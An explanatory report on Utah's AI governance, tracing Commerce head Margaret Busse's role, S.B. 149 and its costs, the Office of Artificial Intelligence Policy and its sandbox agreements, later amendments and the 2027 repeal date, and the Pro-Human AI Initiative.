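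Busse told Utah Business that AI regulation "came into my lap" when she "had no additional capacity". She did not say who gave it to her. The magazine wrote that she "spearheaded" the drafting of Utah's AI rules, and the Utah Governor's Office credits her with leading the state's approach, including the creation of its AI office. But Cullimore and Moss convened the task force and sponsored the bill. Busse probably helped shape the policy as a member of the task force and then took charge of carrying it out. It is unclear how much of the bill she or her staff wrote.

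Busse does not explain in her interviews why the legislature gave the work to Commerce, and the bill gives no reason. The sponsors may have discussed the choice in the committee hearings or floor debates.

AI policy most likely came to the department because it already did related work. It licensed therapists and other professionals whose work chatbots were beginning to imitate, and its Division of Consumer Protection dealt with deceptive businesses. It also had a small advisory unit, the Office of Professional Licensure Review.

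### S.B. 149 and its cost

Cullimore sponsored S.B. 149 in the Senate and Moss handled it in the House. The legislature published the bill on 25 January 2024. It passed the Senate 26–0 on 13 February and the House 73–0 on 28 February, and nobody voted against it at any recorded stage, according to the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024). Cox signed it on 13 March, and it took effect on 1 May.

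The bill appropriated no money. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note S.B. 149* (2024), dated 30 January, estimated that the new office would cost the department $186,800 in the 2024 fiscal year and $934,000 in the next, or about $1.12 million in all. It estimated that the Attorney General's Office would need another $132,800 for extra cases. These figures covered the period up to 1 May 2025, when the law was due to expire.

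The department's share would come from the Commerce Service Account. This would reduce the surplus that the account passes to the state's General Fund, so the General Fund would indirectly bear most of the cost. The analysts also expected companies to pay $2,500 each to register for the new testing programme, and about 70 companies to pay fines of $800. A Senate committee amended the bill nine days after these forecasts.

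### What the law assigns to whom

The section numbers in S.B. 149 are out of date. The provisions on the office are now in Title 13, Chapter 72 of the Utah Code, *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (Utah Legislature, 2024). The disclosure rules are in Chapter 77, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025).

| Who | Main duties and powers | Current section |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Runs the learning laboratory, consults businesses, makes rules for the programme and reports to a legislative committee before 30 November each year | 13-72-201 and 13-72-301 |
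| Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Enters into agreements with companies that test AI products, and audits the tests | 13-72-401 to 13-72-403 |
| Head of the department | Appoints the office's director | 13-72-201 |
| Division of Consumer Protection | Enforces the disclosure rules, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and can sue | 13-77-105 |

The only power Chapter 72 gives specifically to Busse's post is to appoint the director. Otherwise she relies on her general authority over the department. She might also have to approve some company agreements, since the head of any agency whose rules are involved must take part.

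Chapter 77 prevents a business from escaping consumer protection law by blaming its AI. Katie Hass, the Consumer Protection director, said in KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws* that "the chatbot did it" will not be an excuse.

The duty to disclose depends on who is using the AI. An ordinary business doesn't have to tell customers they are dealing with AI unless they clearly ask. A licensed professional must tell clients at the start, but only when the interaction is "high-risk", for example because the AI collects health data or gives legal advice that a client might rely on for a major decision. Neither faces enforcement over disclosure if the AI clearly discloses that it is AI at the start and throughout the interaction.

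The Utah Legislature rewrote these rules through S.B. 226, the *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), again sponsored by Cullimore and Moss. The bill mostly narrowed the duty to disclose, although KSL presented it as a strengthening. The original law, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), required professionals to disclose any client interaction with generative AI during a licensed service, whatever the risk, and had no exemption for AI that identifies itself.

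### The office and its director

TechBuzz News (2024) reported that the department announced Zachary Boyd's appointment as director on 30 April 2024, the day before the law took effect. Boyd taught applied mathematics at BYU. The office formally opened on 8 July with an event in Salt Lake City, where Cox, Busse, Cullimore and Moss spoke. TownLift listed three other staff members: a research fellow, a legal analyst and a policy adviser.

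Boyd still directed the office in late November 2026 and was on long-term leave from BYU, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Meet the Staff*. The page listed nine people, including a consultant and a legal intern.

Busse told KSL's *'Trust in technology'* that the office's two main functions were to offer companies regulatory relief where it could and to study policy questions for the legislature. These functions correspond to the task force's goals of fostering innovation and of observing and learning. The studies take place in the learning laboratory. The office chooses a topic, which the law calls a "learning agenda", and brings in academics, companies and public advocates to work on proposals.

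The first topic was generative AI in mental health care, where the department was already changing the licensing rules for human therapists. At the launch, Busse asked which chatbot activities should need a licence and how to protect the private information people share with chatbots. She also thought chatbots might help, because demand for care exceeded supply.

The study led to a white paper and contributed directly to H.B. 452, according to the Pro-Human AI Initiative's *About the Initiative*. That law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and protects users' personal information. This is the clearest case of the office's research becoming law, although the account comes from the state itself. The Utah Department of Commerce then announced that the office was asking the public to suggest its next topic. By June 2025 the office planned to work on deepfakes and AI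 companions, according to the summary of SCSP's podcast interview with Busse, *Margaret Busse on Balancing Innovation and Protection* (2025).

### How a regulatory mitigation agreement works

The office can also let a company test an AI product that existing law might block. Boyd told KSL that such a product "may be illegal because of laws that were written 50 years ago", or its legal position may be unclear. A temporary trial gives the state data it can use to write permanent rules. The office now calls the programme its "AI Sandbox", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

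ElizaChat, a startup in Lehi, Utah, was the first company to apply. It was developing an AI mental health service for young people and had recently raised $1.5 million, TechBuzz News reported. Under the current rules, an application like ElizaChat's would go through these steps:

1. **The company identifies a legal obstacle.** Utah's AI law does not exempt chatbots from professional licensing. If ElizaChat's product came too close to therapy, the company could face penalties for unlicensed practice.
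2. **It applies to the office.** It must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, a plan to monitor and limit the risks, and a test of suitable size and length. The product must also offer substantial potential benefits to consumers that may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement.
3. **The office consults the responsible agency.** For therapy, this would be the Division of Professional Licensing. The office can also ask outside experts.
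4. **The parties agree terms.** The agreement must specify the legal relief, the safeguards, what the company will tell consumers and what it will report to the state. It may also limit the number of users or the area. The relief could be lower fines, or time to correct a violation before any penalty.
5. **The company runs the test for up to 12 months.** The office audits it regularly and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The company must still obey every law that the agreement does not waive or modify.
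6. **The office extends or ends the test.** It can grant two extensions of 12 months each, for a maximum of three years. It also reports its agreements and findings to legislators, who decide whether to change the law.

ElizaChat applied under the 2024 version of the law, which allowed only one extension and did not require regular audits. Companies had to immediately report any incident that harmed a consumer or breached someone's privacy. Legislators repealed that duty in 2026, though an individual agreement can still include it. The reports of ElizaChat's application omit the relief it wanted and the safeguards it offered.

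A 2026 agreement lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, except those for controlled substances, with a doctor checking every prescription for the first 250 patients. In comments to KSL, Busse predicted that the AI would "probably be more thorough" than physicians.

### Objections to the state's approach

Dave Barney, ElizaChat's chief executive, said at the launch that the more his company told the state, "the better opportunity we have to shape policy". That prospect encourages companies to be candid, which the office needs if it is to learn anything. It also lets companies seeking relief influence the rules they will later have to follow. The audits and the state's right to end an agreement reduce this risk, and legislators have the final say on any permanent change. However, much of the evidence from a trial still comes from the company.

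The documented criticism is more general. According to KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?*, Senator Dan McCay said at a legislative hearing in September 2026 that he was "cautious" about the idea that government would make things better. He pointed out that companies already face legal consequences if their technology causes harm, and feared that too much oversight would put American laboratories behind Chinese ones. His objection applies more to new regulation than to mitigation agreements, which relax rules.

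Cox had answered a similar argument in 2024 by calling the choice between regulating companies and letting them innovate a "false choice". He said the state could work with companies to avoid regulating too much or too little.

Representative Ken Ivory, by contrast, asked Boyd why the office was not more concerned about dangerous AI. Boyd replied that very capable systems could be dangerous, but that current ones did not pose "a real extinction level risk" and his office was not recommending a state plan for such a risk. He suggested that legislators could protect whistleblowers and require companies to report their systems' capabilities. Cox had asked Congress for similar measures that week.

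### Later amendments and the 2027 expiry date

The legislature originally gave the office one year. S.B. 149 set the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act to be repealed on 1 May 2025, but S.B. 332, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), moved the date to 1 July 2027. Cullimore and Moss sponsored this bill too. It would normally have taken effect on 7 May 2025, six days after the Act was due to expire, which is presumably why it allowed for an earlier start if two-thirds of each house approved it.

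H.B. 320, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), took effect on 6 May 2026. Representative Paul Cutler sponsored it, with Cullimore as Senate sponsor. As well as adding the audits and the second extension, it made three changes to the office's work:

- The office can now sign a "joint interpretation agreement", which clarifies how an existing law applies to an AI product. This may help a company that needs certainty and not an exemption.
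- Courts, public schools and universities, and local governments can take part in agreements. Previously only state agencies could join the office and the company.
- The learning laboratory's purpose is now to encourage "responsible deployment" of AI in Utah, where the 2024 law had "development".

H.B. 320 did not change the expiry date, and the Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) still lists 1 July 2027. The last regular session in which legislators can renew the Act before then starts in January 2027. The repeal would end the office, the learning laboratory and the agreements. It does not cover Chapter 77, so the Division of Consumer Protection would keep its AI disclosure rules.

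### The Pro-Human AI Initiative

Busse's role in AI policy widened in autumn 2025, when Cox asked her and Moss to convene experts on a statewide programme. By then Moss had left the legislature to run the Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity, the state's business development agency. Their work shaped the programme's main areas, according to the Pro-Human AI Initiative.

Cox announced the initiative on 2 December 2025 at an AI summit in Salt Lake City. KSL's *Humankind reckoning* (2025) listed the initiative's six areas as workforce, industry, state government, academia, public policy and learning. The state committed $10 million to preparing workers for AI and planned a university consortium, according to Deseret News (2025). Cox also wanted rules to protect young people from harmful products such as sexualised AI companions.

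Busse has connected this concern to the state's lawsuits against social media companies. She told KSL that AI companies were using the same business models "that made social media bad", which were based on collecting data and making money from it. That month she, Cox and Moss also argued in *National Review* for a strong national framework for AI, according to Utah Policy's *America needs AI that is pro-human*.

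The two agencies named the initiative's task force on 25 February 2026, with Busse and Moss as co-chairs, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Announces Pro-Human AI Task Force Members* (2026). Cullimore, now the Senate majority leader, is also a member, so the task force includes all three people most closely involved in S.B. 149 in 2023 and 2024. Other members include the president of Western Governors University and a BYU professor, according to the Pro-Human AI Initiative's *Pro-Human AI Task Force*. The initiative's website now lists seven areas, or "pillars".

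The co-chairs lead the task force, but Boyd's office does some of the daily work, and one of his policy advisers is the initiative's project manager. Legislators are still responsible for any new laws. In early 2026 the initiative supported bills on deepfakes and AI companions, KSL reported, while Representative Doug Fiefia separately proposed safety and whistleblower rules for developers of the most advanced models.

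Cox extended the initiative to the state's own use of AI through an executive order. He signed it on 6 October 2026, according to KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's notice of the signing is dated 30 October, which must be a mistake, since KSL reported the signing more than three weeks earlier.

The order gives the leading role to the Department of Government Operations, whose commissioner, Marvin Dodge, is also on the task force. The department will direct AI improvements across the state government and set security safeguards. The Division of Technology Services and the Division of Human Resource Management will design AI training for state employees.

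The Department of Commerce would have the same duties as other agencies, and KSL reported no special task for it or for Busse. Agencies would have to look for cost-effective uses of AI, train their staff and be open about how AI contributes to decisions. They must also include human review when they explore automated services that could affect a person's rights. That requirement could matter most to Commerce in licensing, if the department ever uses AI to help decide who can practise a profession.
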